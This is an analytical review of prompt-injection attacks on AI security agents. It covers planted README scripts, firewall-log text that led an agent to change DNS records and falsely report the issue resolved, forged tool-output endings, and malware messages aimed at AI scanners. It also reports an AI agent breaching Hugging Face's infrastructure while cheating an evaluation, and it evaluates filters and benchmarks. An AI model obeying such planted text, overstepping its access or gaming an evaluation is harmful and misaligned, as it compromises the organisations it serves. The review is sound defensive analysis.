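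The researchers gave each agent a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked it to perform security testing on the folder. They had added a few files to the copy. A short passage in the README, the introductory document included with most software, recommended running a script as a routine security check. The script mentioned well-known code checkers but also launched the attacker's program. The researchers had placed the source code of a harmless tool with the same name next to the program, so that the program looked like the compiled version of that tool.

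Both agents read the README, inspected the files, judged them safe and ran the program without asking the user. Milanov and Khlaaf had designed the files to fool Sonnet 4.6, but they also worked on the other three models. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to geopy, and in some Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models still ran it. *LogJack* left open whether a model ever detects an attack and then goes along with it. These runs come close to an example, but the models noticed only that something was odd, not that it was malicious.

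The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they could see any prompt injection in geopy's source code, and neither found the injection. The AI Now Institute cautions that the answer depends on the model, the context and the wording of the question.

The attack works only if the user has turned on one of the two automatic modes and has the agent examine code that an attacker has altered. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's machine or to the agent's settings files. Tampering with those files triggers a warning in Claude Code to check that the user trusts the folder, but a README does not. An attacker could get the files into a real library by maintaining it or by breaking into the maintainer's account. Some organisations update their libraries automatically, and if they had an agent check each update for tampering, the check itself would set off the attack.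 The Hacker News knew of no use of Friendly Fire outside the laboratory.

The wording of the request may also have helped the attack. Security testing often involves running code, so running a project's own security script looks like part of the job. An agent told only to read the code and list its flaws might have had less reason to run the script.

### Whether a model update could fix it

Milanov and Khlaaf believe that the flaws "cannot be remediated at the model level", because language models are inherently prone to prompt injection. The Hacker News paraphrased this as the better-known claim that no model update can fix the problem. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* quotes Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, who agrees. He says that an attack that works unchanged on two vendors' products and "four model generations" points to a structural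 property of these agents rather than a bug.

The attack succeeded against all four models, which shows that the weakness is common but not that every future model will have it. Three of the models come from one company, and presumably nobody had trained any of the four to resist this attack. Models can resist some attacks of this kind. Claude Code had already stopped a cruder one, in which the maintainer of a testing library planted an order for agents to delete code.

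Friendly Fire also probably doesn't depend on the confusion between instructions and data that makes prompt injection so hard to fix. An agent could know that a stranger wrote the README and still decide that running the project's security script was sensible, and a hurried human reviewer might do the same. The mistake is to trust a program because the material under review recommends it. A developer could train a model not to run anything from a project it is checking unless it is in a sandbox, which seems much easier to teach than telling instructions from data in general. This would have a drawback, since some security tests require running the code.

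But training can only lower the odds that an attack succeeds, and attackers can keep adapting. Milanov and Khlaaf also succeeded when they planted their text in the files where projects keep standing instructions for agents. Their claim is right if a fix has to stop every attack, but they haven't shown that an update couldn't make the attack succeed only rarely. They say they repeated it "numerous times, with success", but they don't give a success rate, so readers can't tell whether newer models already resist it more often than older ones.

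Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that training can't remove the weakness, but in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames the design of agents that read untrusted material, run commands and reach sensitive systems in a single process, with only a classifier to stop them. In its policy brief, the AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure at all.

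Friendly Fire is good evidence against the design Mahammadli describes, but it doesn't support such broad advice. Milanov and Khlaaf tested only agents that could run commands, and they didn't weigh the risk against the benefit of the flaws these agents find. They also doubt that human approval would help, citing research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests. The worry is reasonable, but they didn't test whether a developer asked to approve the script would have refused.

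Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, argues that Codex's default settings would block most of the attack even if the model were fooled. He says that Codex by default asks the user before it acts, runs commands without network access and prevents them from writing outside the project folder. He reports no test of this. The defaults also help less in auto-review, where the classifier can approve a command's request for wider access. Vaughan adds that Codex's main sandbox has no known escape flaws like the two in Claude Code's sandbox that AI Now cites. But Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes an escape flaw that a malicious project could exploit in the part of Codex that runs JavaScript. Milanov and Khlaaf did not try to escape from a sandbox, so their demonstration doesn't show how much a good one would help.

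They informed both Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack falls outside the companies' disclosure policies. Neither company answered ITPro's request for comment before publication, so it isn't clear whether either disputes any of this.

### Ghostjacking: blocked requests that still reach the agent

A careful user has less reason to distrust a log from the organisation's own firewall than a stranger's README. Tenet exploited this in Ghostjacking, which it presented at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026.

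In the firewall version, the attacker sends a web request and, in the field that identifies the browser, plants text that imitates a security scanner's finding. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the request but logs the text. In the demonstration, Cursor, a coding agent, reviewed the log. Its owner had allowed it to read Cloudflare's records and change Cloudflare's settings. Cursor responded to the fake finding by changing the domain's DNS records, which let the attacker redirect the organisation's web traffic and email. According to SecurityWeek, the agent then reported the issue as resolved.

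The firewall kept the request from reaching the web server, but its log carried the text to an agent that could redirect the whole domain, which a web server usually cannot do.

The success rate of nine in ten against Claude Code comes from Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 per cent to nearly 100. Tenet also describes a laboratory test in which one AI agent refined an attack on another, using each refusal to work out what wording the target would accept. If the firewall text came from a similar process, the figure is the success rate of a refined attack. A determined attacker could refine an attack in the same way, but most attackers would probably succeed less often.

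Estimates of how many organisations are exposed vary even more. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. Its figures are market shares, with 42 per cent of these companies using Cloudflare and 48 per cent using Datadog, a monitoring service. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to this attack only if it has also connected an agent that can read the logs and change the settings. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Those six are about 1 per cent of the Fortune 500, although Tenet may well have missed some.

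Tenet carried out similar attacks through Datadog and Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Websites often expose the keys that visitors' browsers use to send reports to these services. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. An attacker can use such a key to submit a false error with a harmful "fix". In the Datadog attack, this led Claude Code to run the attacker's code and leak cloud credentials.

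In the Sentry attack, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the false error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the fix. By then, nothing showed that the fix had come from an error report, so even a coding agent that distrusted such reports would have had little reason to reject it. A SOC that has one agent summarise alerts for another could lose track of where its evidence came from in the same way.

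Tenet told all three companies in June. It says they fixed what they could but cannot close the underlying weakness themselves. Callahan reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. The companies have a point, because an error tracker has to accept reports from strangers' browsers and a firewall log has to show what the firewall blocked. The agent's owner decides whether an agent that reads these records can also change DNS settings.

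Tenet advises owners to deny agents outbound network access by default. This would stop the downloads and the credential theft, but probably not the change to the DNS records, since the agent made that change through a connection its owner had approved. Tenet also recommends that a person approve each command, which would at least give someone a chance to notice.

### A penetration-testing agent that its target takes over

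Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked an agent that does this work, built on the open-source framework CAI. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI. Rynning, who works for Oracle, discovered and reported the weakness.

The agent visited a web server that the attacker controlled, where a page announced a vulnerability and included an encoded command. The agent treated this as a finding, decoded the command and prepared to run it. Running it would have given the attacker remote control of the tester's machine. The researchers stopped the agent at that point, less than 20 seconds after it first contacted the server. In another version, the agent sent the server the settings of the machine it ran on, including a secret key. A hostile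 server could collect such keys from every tester whose agent visited it.

This kind of agent may be especially easy to hijack because its owner has told it to exploit any weakness it finds, so running an unfamiliar command fits its task. CAI already labelled the server's replies as data, but this didn't prevent the attack. Some of the pages also contained a forged end to the tool's output, much like the forged endings that got past Pandey and Bhujang's tags.

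The researchers tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded (91 per cent). They also claim a success rate of 100 per cent, meaning that each version worked at least once. Success rates by category ranged from 70 per cent for instructions hidden in comments to 100 per cent for direct commands.

They then added four layers of defence:

- The agent's commands run inside a container, an isolated environment that the user can discard afterwards.
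- The tool that fetches web pages searches them for signs of an attack and labels the content as data.
- Another check prevents the agent from saving scripts that decode and run hidden commands.
- Filters look for suspicious patterns in what the agent reads and in the commands it proposes, and an AI model helps to analyse the less obvious cases.

With these defences, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. However, the developers knew the attacks when they wrote the rules, and one rule looks for a phrase that appears in the attacks. Blocking these attacks was worth doing, but the result is weak evidence that the defences would stop attacks with different wording. Even if the attacks had been new to the defences, 14 distinct versions would be a small sample, since zero successes in 14 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 23 per cent.

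The test also doesn't show which layer stopped which attack. The container limits what a hijacked agent can damage, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking, so the other three layers must have stopped most of the attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile and expect each new model capability to create new ways around it.

### Forensic agents on compromised machines

CAI's agent starts from a machine that the attacker doesn't control, but forensic investigators examine machines after a break-in, when the attacker may have been able to change anything on them. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima attacked an agent connected to Velociraptor, which collects evidence from machines and can also run commands on them.

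He planted text in a scheduled task, a Windows feature that runs programs at set times and that intruders often use to keep their access. The text included punctuation that made it look as if the tool's reply had ended and a new message had begun. The model reads such punctuation as ordinary text and has to infer where each field ends. A parser knows where each field ends, which is why programmers often assume that structured data resists prompt injection.

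Nakajima used this to get three results. In the first, the agent reported that it had found no threat. In the second, it described a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as suspicious and made up reasons. In the third and most serious, it used Velociraptor's elevated privileges to run the attacker's program, then ran commands on a connected Linux machine and sent data out through one of Velociraptor's functions. Nakajima also planted text in a suspicious web server's reply, which the agent read when it looked up the server.

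He measured success only for hiding the threat, with four models, four ways of asking and 50 trials of each combination:

| Request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured report | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise assessment | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

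The way the analyst asks matters. Qwen, the model Nakajima used for his demonstrations, went from 0 per cent with the structured request to 100 per cent with the next one. He credits the structured request's fixed output format and objectives.

The format may have helped less than this suggests. The structured request also told the model which signs of an intrusion to look for, and its example answer described a suspicious task and gave reasons, while the casual request asked for one sentence. A model that imitated the example would be more likely to report a threat, which is the opposite of what the attacker wanted. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, fixed answers only halved the success of false claims of authority in labelling. A fairer test would keep the format but use an example with no threat.

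Nakajima gave the agent administrator access in his demonstrations, although Velociraptor's investigator role is usually enough for forensic work. That role would have prevented the agent from running the attacker's program, but not from hiding the threat or flagging the Edge task as malicious, both of which require only read access to the evidence.

### Summaries that change the facts

LevelBlue's demonstrations needed no privileges either. Besides the failed Windows login, its consultant planted text in a web server's log and in an SSH login attempt. In the web log, the attack worked through both the browser's identification and the address of the requested page. Each time, the model replaced the real source address in its summary with a false one. He used a different model for each of the three services, but LevelBlue doesn't name the models. It shows one output for each test, so readers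 can't tell how many attempts he made.

The consultant ran these tests on a short prompt he wrote to imitate a SOC assistant, not on a commercial SOC product. Microsoft's decision not to fix the long usernames immediately doesn't show whether its AI agents could resist the planted text, because, as LevelBlue explains, his report to Microsoft concerned the length of the Windows fields.

### Where the boundaries were missing

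| Demonstration | What the agent read | What it could do | Missing boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly Fire | A library's README and added files | Run programs on the user's machine | Between the code under review and that machine |
| Ghostjacking through Cloudflare | Requests that a firewall had blocked | Change the domain's DNS records | Between reading logs and changing settings |
| Ghostjacking through Sentry | Another agent's account of a false error | Run code on a developer's machine | Between a stranger's claim and an agent's conclusion |
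| CAI | Web pages from the target | Run commands on the tester's machine | Between the target's pages and the tester's command line |
| Velociraptor | Scheduled tasks and replies from suspicious servers | Report findings and run commands on several machines | Between evidence and the tool's own messages, and between collecting evidence and running commands |
| LevelBlue | Fields in web, SSH and Windows logs | Write a summary | Between the attacker's text and the recorded facts |

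Some of these agents had powers they didn't need. An agent that reviews blocked requests doesn't need to change DNS records, so its owner could separate reading from acting without making the agent much less useful. CAI is harder to protect, because a penetration tester that can't run commands is useless. Its owner has to accept that the agent will sometimes run the wrong command and limit what that command can reach. Code review falls between the two, since an agent can find many flaws by reading and needs to run the code only for some tests.

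LevelBlue's summaries need a different remedy. The log held the true source address in a separate field, so a program could have copied it into the summary instead of leaving the model to write it. This would have corrected the false address in all three tests, but it wouldn't help when a model leaves an attack out of its summary.

### Why a demonstration gives no frequency

A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but how often it would succeed against real organisations depends on several conditions. The organisation must have a susceptible agent, an attacker must plant the text, the agent must read and follow it, and nothing must stop the resulting action. Demonstrators usually arrange most of these conditions themselves. Tenet's nine-in-ten figure estimates only the chance that Claude Code follows the text once it has read it. If analysts asked an agent to review a random one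 in 20 blocked requests, a single planted request would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time, even if Tenet's figure is right.

Researchers also choose what to publish, and a demonstration can look the same whether the attack worked on the first attempt or only after 100 different wordings. AI Now warns that changes Anthropic or OpenAI make to their products could alter its results. Published results could also understate the danger. Milanov and Khlaaf published before trying to disguise their program further, and an attacker with more time might do better.

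A SOC doesn't have to know how often Ghostjacking works before it removes DNS permissions from an agent that only reads logs, because the agent doesn't need those permissions. But if an agent has to run commands to be useful, the SOC has to weigh the time the agent saves against the likely harm, which requires knowing how often these attacks happen and succeed.

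## Attacks and failures recorded in the field

Malware authors have been writing messages to AI analysts since at least June 2025. That month, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malicious Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained a message telling any AI reading the code to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware.

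The message failed against both models the researchers tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. They describe only one test of each, but the result fits Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, in which stock instructions like this one never got the model to label an attack benign. Skynet looked unfinished, since it printed the files it was supposed to steal instead of sending them out. The researchers could only guess why its author had included the message. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls Skynet the first known malware designed to trick AI-based security tools, but acknowledges that the trick failed.

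Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* describes a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code, that contained a note claiming the code was legitimate and already tested. Investigators believe the package's author wanted to sway AI scanners, but that doesn't tell us whether the note affected any scanner's results.

### Fake errors and forbidden subjects

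SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more careful attempt, in a program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links the program to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, full disks, exhausted memory and repeated failures. Much like the forged endings in the log experiments, the markers around these messages imitate those an analysis tool might use to separate its instructions from the sample. An agent that treated the messages as real might abandon the analysis because its session appeared to have failed.

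SentinelLABS found the messages by examining the file without running it, and did not report testing them on a model. At the time, none of VirusTotal's static engines detected the file. Static engines look for known patterns in a file and don't follow plain-language instructions, so their failure to detect it isn't evidence that the messages worked.

The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) states as fact that the malware causes triage agents to misread or abort their analysis, which enables data theft. It is an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. Someone counting successful attacks from the monitor could easily include Gaslight, even though SentinelLABS had reported only what the malware's messages were meant to do.

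A large campaign of malicious packages on npm and PyPI, the equivalent library for Python, provides better evidence of an effect. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a file from this campaign that steals developers' credentials. The file opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material on subjects that models usually refuse to discuss, so the attackers were using Tracebit's trick against defenders. Socket, which scans open-source packages, warns that the comment can cause refusals or confusion in weak scanners, but it doesn't report testing this.

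JFrog, another company that sells package security, did test a sample from the campaign, though not necessarily the same file. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes giving the sample to several models through chatbots, APIs and a coding agent, and to one model run locally. The file opened with text about classified documents on weapons. Claude's guardrails blocked the analysis in every set-up. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

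Cohen says the blocked models had not been fooled. He watched them begin to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before a separate safety layer deleted the answer. If a scanner treats a missing answer as a clean result, the malware gets through even though the model recognised it.

He blames the planted text for the refusals, but he doesn't report testing the file with that text removed. The rest of the file was real malware, which might have triggered the guardrails on its own. Guzmán Lorenzo's tests give some reason to suspect this, since Claude Opus 4.6 ignored references to weapons in harmless code but refused to analyse some code that worked like malware. Tom's Hardware mentions that a chat was paused when a user asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the Hades file. That test has the same problem, and the outlet calls it "by no means scientific".

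The text in Skynet failed in its publisher's tests, and SentinelLABS has published no test of the text in Gaslight. The campaign that Socket and JFrog describe may well have used text that stops some models, but neither company identifies an organisation whose scanner let the malware through because of that text.

Cohen also advises treating planted text as a sign that a file is malicious, regardless of the model's verdict. This makes sense for software packages, whose authors rarely have an innocent reason to include text meant to influence a malware scanner, but less sense for web pages, as the surveys below show.

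### CrowdStrike's 90 organisations

Two widely available figures from 2026 seem to measure how common these attacks are. One comes from the security company CrowdStrike (2026), which announced on 24 February that attackers had exploited generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations by injecting malicious prompts that produced commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. A CrowdStrike blog post from the same day dates these cases to 2025, and the infographic for the company's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) specifies that the tools were the organisations' own.

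CrowdStrike counted organisations, not attacks, so one malicious package that reached 90 customers could account for the whole figure. CrowdStrike did not break the cases down, explain what qualified an organisation for the count or give the number of organisations it examined in either the announcement or the blog post. If it examined 1,000 organisations that use AI tools, 90 would be 9 per cent of them, compared with 0.3 per cent if it examined 30,000.

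The cases may also have little to do with AI security agents. Generative AI tools include chatbots and coding assistants, and CrowdStrike doesn't say that any of the exploited tools did security work. Its description would also fit malware already on a machine that ran the owner's AI tool and prompted it directly, with no need to hide text in anything the tool was reading. A broad count could include tampering with a tool before its owner installed it, as happened with Amazon's Q coding extension in 2025.

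The figure still suggests that criminals have moved beyond experiments and now use their victims' AI tools to steal. But a SOC can't use it to estimate how often planted text will mislead its triage agent.

### Google's 32 per cent rise

Google reported in April 2026 that malicious prompt injections on the web had risen by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers searched monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for phrases common in prompt injections. They used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally to its page, then reviewed the results by hand.

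Most of the injections Google's researchers found were not malicious by their definition. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone, recommend a business or leave the site alone, and others wanted to add context to summaries. The researchers classed attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious. Even these came mostly from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and showed little sign of the advanced methods in published research. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint and reports that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites, which it takes as a sign of organised tooling.

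Google doesn't give the counts behind the 32 per cent rise it reports. If cases rose from 25 to 33, the increase could easily be chance, since the expected random variation in the difference between two such counts is about 8. The same percentage increase from 2,500 to 3,300 would be hard to explain by chance, at least if the cases were independent.

The injections Google counted may not be independent, because a site owner can add the same text to thousands of pages at once. Google doesn't say whether it counted pages, sites or separate texts. The snapshots also range from 2 billion to 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for their size. Most social media is missing from the archive. The rise is therefore weak evidence of growing interest among attackers. It isn't evidence about attacks on security agents, because a page can carry an injection for years without any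 agent reading it.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for nearly 4,000 suspicious phrases. Of 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as instructions to an AI. The rest were mostly things like tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The survey is more informative because it includes its totals, which let readers calculate how common these instructions were. The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million.

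Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, separate websites), and the sites' own operators had written about 80 per cent of the injections. One template, which asks for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Changes at just those two hosts between surveys would have sharply altered a count of pages.

Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the planted text up to 8 per cent of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input preserved the page's structure. These rates are estimates for existing injections, most of which are crude. Someone who wants to mislead a particular SOC can write a better one. The search also relied on known phrases, so it would probably have missed injections like Gaslight's fake error messages.

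### The breach at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of AI tools in a real investigation came after a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company has not reported that planted text was involved. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models were responsible and had been trying to cheat on an evaluation. The models ran code on a machine that processes datasets, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

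Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI gave the first warning of the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security data, and several of these signals together revealed the intrusion. This is good evidence that AI triage can help catch a serious attack. It would be stronger if Hugging Face had said how many false alarms the system raises or whether its ordinary detection rules would have caught the same activity.

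There may also have been a delay before anyone acted on the early signals. After the breach, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company doesn't say how long alerts took to reach a responder during the attack, but the change suggests that weekend alerting hadn't worked well.

The investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending large amounts of real attack code and commands to the providers, whose guardrails blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said they "refused a large part of that work". The ordinary evidence of an intrusion triggered these refusals, without the specially written text that Tracebit and the package attackers had needed.

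Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Agents using this model reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

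The disclosure doesn't explain how staff checked the timeline, which matters because a model can produce a convincing account that contains mistakes. Running a model in-house also doesn't make it better at resisting planted text. GLM-5.2 still had to read thousands of commands that the intruder had chosen, and an intruder who expected this could have written some of them to manipulate it.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. The company distributes open models, so it has an interest in this advice, but the advice seems sound. Without a backup, a SOC whose usual model won't process the evidence has to choose and test another one during the intrusion. Hugging Face adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Providers have difficulty telling investigators from intruders, because a request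 full of attack code looks much the same from either.

### Why these reports don't add up to a rate

Calculating how often an attack succeeds requires counting the failures too. The researchers who found Skynet and Gaslight had the files but no record of which AI tools had read them or with what results. Counting reports doesn't help much either. Socket links 471 malicious package versions to one campaign, which several companies and news outlets covered, so a careless count could treat one group's idea as hundreds of cases.

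Field reports also overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice, so they can understate how often attacks succeed. Suppose attackers plant text in 100 alerts and the text makes the agent close 20 of them. Analysts later discover only one of those 20, because nobody has a reason to look at closed alerts again. They notice the text in 40 of the 80 alerts that stayed open. Their records then show one success in 41 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

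Reports of attacks with other aims are probably biased in the opposite direction. An organisation will notice if its agent deletes files, and may have to disclose it, but it has little reason to announce that an agent read a malicious instruction and ignored it. Public reports could therefore overstate how often attacks that cause visible damage succeed, while understating the success of attacks that hide intrusions.

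Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection. That doesn't make the reports wrong, and these companies have malware samples and customer data that outside researchers lack. Check Point even published a test in which the attack failed. But the companies choose which cases to publish and what to count, and outsiders often can't check the results. In a method note to a later report, CrowdStrike says that its source is proprietary intelligence and that some figures may cover only part of the period.

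Better records could fix much of this. An organisation would need to count the following:

| Question | Cases to count | Total to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| How often do attackers try? | Alerts and files with text addressed to a model | All alerts and files the agent read |
| How often does the text work? | Cases in which removing the text changes the agent's verdict or action | All cases with such text |
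| How often does it cause harm? | Missed intrusions and wrong responses that result from the text | All cases with such text |
| How often do models refuse real evidence? | Requests that the model or its provider refused or cut off | All requests made during investigations |

To count attempted attacks, an organisation has to search everything the agent read, including the alerts it closed. A search for known phrases will miss new ones. It will also match many innocent passages, so people need to review the results. The organisation can estimate how many attacks the search misses by adding harmless test messages with varied wording and checking how many of them the search finds.

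To count successful attacks, the organisation has to record exactly what the model read, its version, its instructions, its verdict and every action it proposed. It can then replay each suspicious case with and without the planted text. It should replay each case several times, because a model can give different answers to the same input. It should also do this soon after the event, because providers withdraw old models. The same comparison would have shown whether the planted text or the malware caused the refusals in Cohen's test.

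Totals would be enough, so organisations wouldn't have to publish their logs, which often contain confidential data. They would need to state the period, the kind of agent and the definition of a success. Google already has a suitable total, the millions of alerts its triage agent has investigated. If it also published how many of those alerts contained text addressed to a model, and how many verdicts changed when the agent investigated them again without that text, a SOC could estimate how often to expect these attacks and how often they would succeed against that agent.

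## Tests of input filters and hardened models

A SOC decides what its agent reads, so it can try to stop planted text before it reaches the model. A program can parse a log field, cap its length, escape it, label its source, classify it or withhold it. Most of these steps check the text's form or origin, and none can check whether its claims are true.

### What each step can verify

Parsing gives a strong guarantee, but only for some fields. A program can check that a source address consists of four numbers from 0 to 255, and an address that passes has no room for a sentence. Port numbers, times and event codes can be checked the same way. Parsing doesn't work for a username or a browser's identification string, because almost any words are valid in them. Even a domain name, which normally contains only letters, digits, hyphens and dots, can hold a sentence with hyphens in place of spaces.

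Sometimes the program can replace the text with a fact about it. After a failed login, it could look up the username and pass the model only the fact that no such account exists. The model then never reads the attacker's words, but it also can't detect that the intruder was trying a list of common account names.

A length cap stops an attacker from flooding the model's context. Eye Security found that OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, copied certain request headers word for word into its own logs, which it may read when troubleshooting. According to PointGuard AI, the fix cleans and shortens the headers. But a claim that an administrator has cleared an event fits easily into 100 characters, and an attacker can split a longer text across several log entries. Karanjai and colleagues call this splitting Context Stitching and report that it succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time. A filter that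 checks entries one by one is unlikely to catch the attack, because no single entry contains the whole instruction.

Escaping changes characters that have a special meaning to a program, such as the line break that ends a log entry. GitHub's *Log injection*, which uses the term in its older sense of forging log entries, warns that an attacker who can insert line breaks can add entries of their own. Example code from SEI, a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, prevents this by indenting every extra line of the user's text, so a parser can tell where the real entries begin. A language model isn't bound by that rule, so a forged ending can mislead it even when every parser reads the log correctly.

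The SIEM can reliably attach provenance labels to fields, but it can't ensure that the model acts on them. The tags that Pandey and Bhujang put around each field barely helped against forged endings in labelling. Labels are more useful to ordinary code. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that controls how information flows through an agent. FIDES restricts what the agent may do with outside text, so it is closer to an action gate than to an input filter.

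A classifier takes the meaning of the text into account. It is usually a small language model, trained on attacks and harmless text, that estimates the probability that a text is an attack. The cloud filters in *LogJack* missed almost every planted command. False alarms are also a problem at the volume a SOC handles. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 fields a day, five of which contain planted text, and a classifier catches four of the five but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Analysts would get about 1,000 false alarms and four correct alerts a day.

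Finally, the program can delete or mask a suspicious field before the model sees it. This prevents the model from following any instructions in the field, but also from investigating the text.

### LogInject: a 90.4 per cent reduction

Karanjai and colleagues also tested several defences together on their benchmark, LogInject-1.0. It contains 12,847 log entries, and 2,569 of them (one in five) are adversarial. The attacks aim to hide activity, create false alarms, steal information or take over the model's output. Their baseline success rate averaged 83.4 per cent across the three models and reached 88.2 per cent. The researchers report that combining input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks gave a 90.4 per cent reduction in attacks and left a residual vulnerability of 8.4 per cent.

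The 90.4 and 8.4 per cent figures don't add up to 100 because they are percentages of different things. A 90.4 per cent reduction leaves 9.6 per cent of the attacks that used to succeed, whereas 8.4 per cent appears to be the share of all attempts that still succeed.

The baseline for the 90.4 per cent reduction is less clear. A fall from the average rate of 83.4 per cent to 8.4 per cent is a reduction of 89.9 per cent. A fall from the highest rate, 88.2 per cent, is a reduction of 90.5 per cent, or 90.4 if the 8.4 was rounded down. The reduction was therefore probably calculated from the highest rate, and the 8.4 per cent may describe only the most vulnerable model. The difference is small, but applying the 90.4 per cent reduction to the average gives a residual rate of 8.0 per cent, not the 8.4 per cent that Karanjai and colleagues report.

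Either way, the defences help a lot. If each attempt has an 83.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker needs only two independent attempts for a better than 95 per cent chance that at least one works. At 8.4 per cent, the attacker needs about 35, which makes the strange usernames easier to notice.

### A filter inside the SIEM

Gazani and colleagues built the first layer of their defence in Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. When a log line matches a known attack pattern, Wazuh moves the suspicious text into a separate field. A script then shortens the text and replaces the known phrases with fixed markers, leaving the source address and other details in the alert. In the second layer, a language model checks the cleaned alert for signs of an attack before triage, then checks the triage answer. The prototype uses the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which runs on the organisation's own machine.

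The researchers first tested Wazuh on a failed SSH login whose username contained a stock override phrase and a lot of padding. Wazuh caught it. This shows that the length cap works, but it is weak evidence of how well the pattern matching works, since they wrote the patterns to catch phrases of this kind.

A harder test used 20 poisoned alerts about events such as a cleared Windows audit log. Eight of the planted texts were meant to override the model's instructions, six to misuse its tools, three to give it a new role and three to extract data. Wazuh caught 3 of the 20 and the model-based check caught 18. The check missed one attempt to misuse tools and one override, and the override took control of the model.

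The two counts add up to 21 for 20 attacks, so at least one attack triggered both layers, and Wazuh may have caught nothing that the model-based check would have missed. Wazuh may be most useful for stopping padding, which these attacks don't seem to have tested.

Eighteen catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of getting past the check, an attacker would need about eight independent attempts at the bottom of that range and about 240 at the top. A SOC would probably accept 240 but not eight, and this test doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

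Gazani and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 texts would have worked on an unprotected model, so the 18 catches may have prevented fewer than 18 successful attacks. They also report results only for poisoned alerts, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 20 out of 20. They instruct the model in its prompt not to block ordinary discussion of prompt injection, a sensible precaution in a SOC, but they don't say how often the model follows that instruction.

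The proposed fix for the two misses is to add the wording of those attacks to the guardrail's examples. This should stop those two texts, but attackers can reword them.
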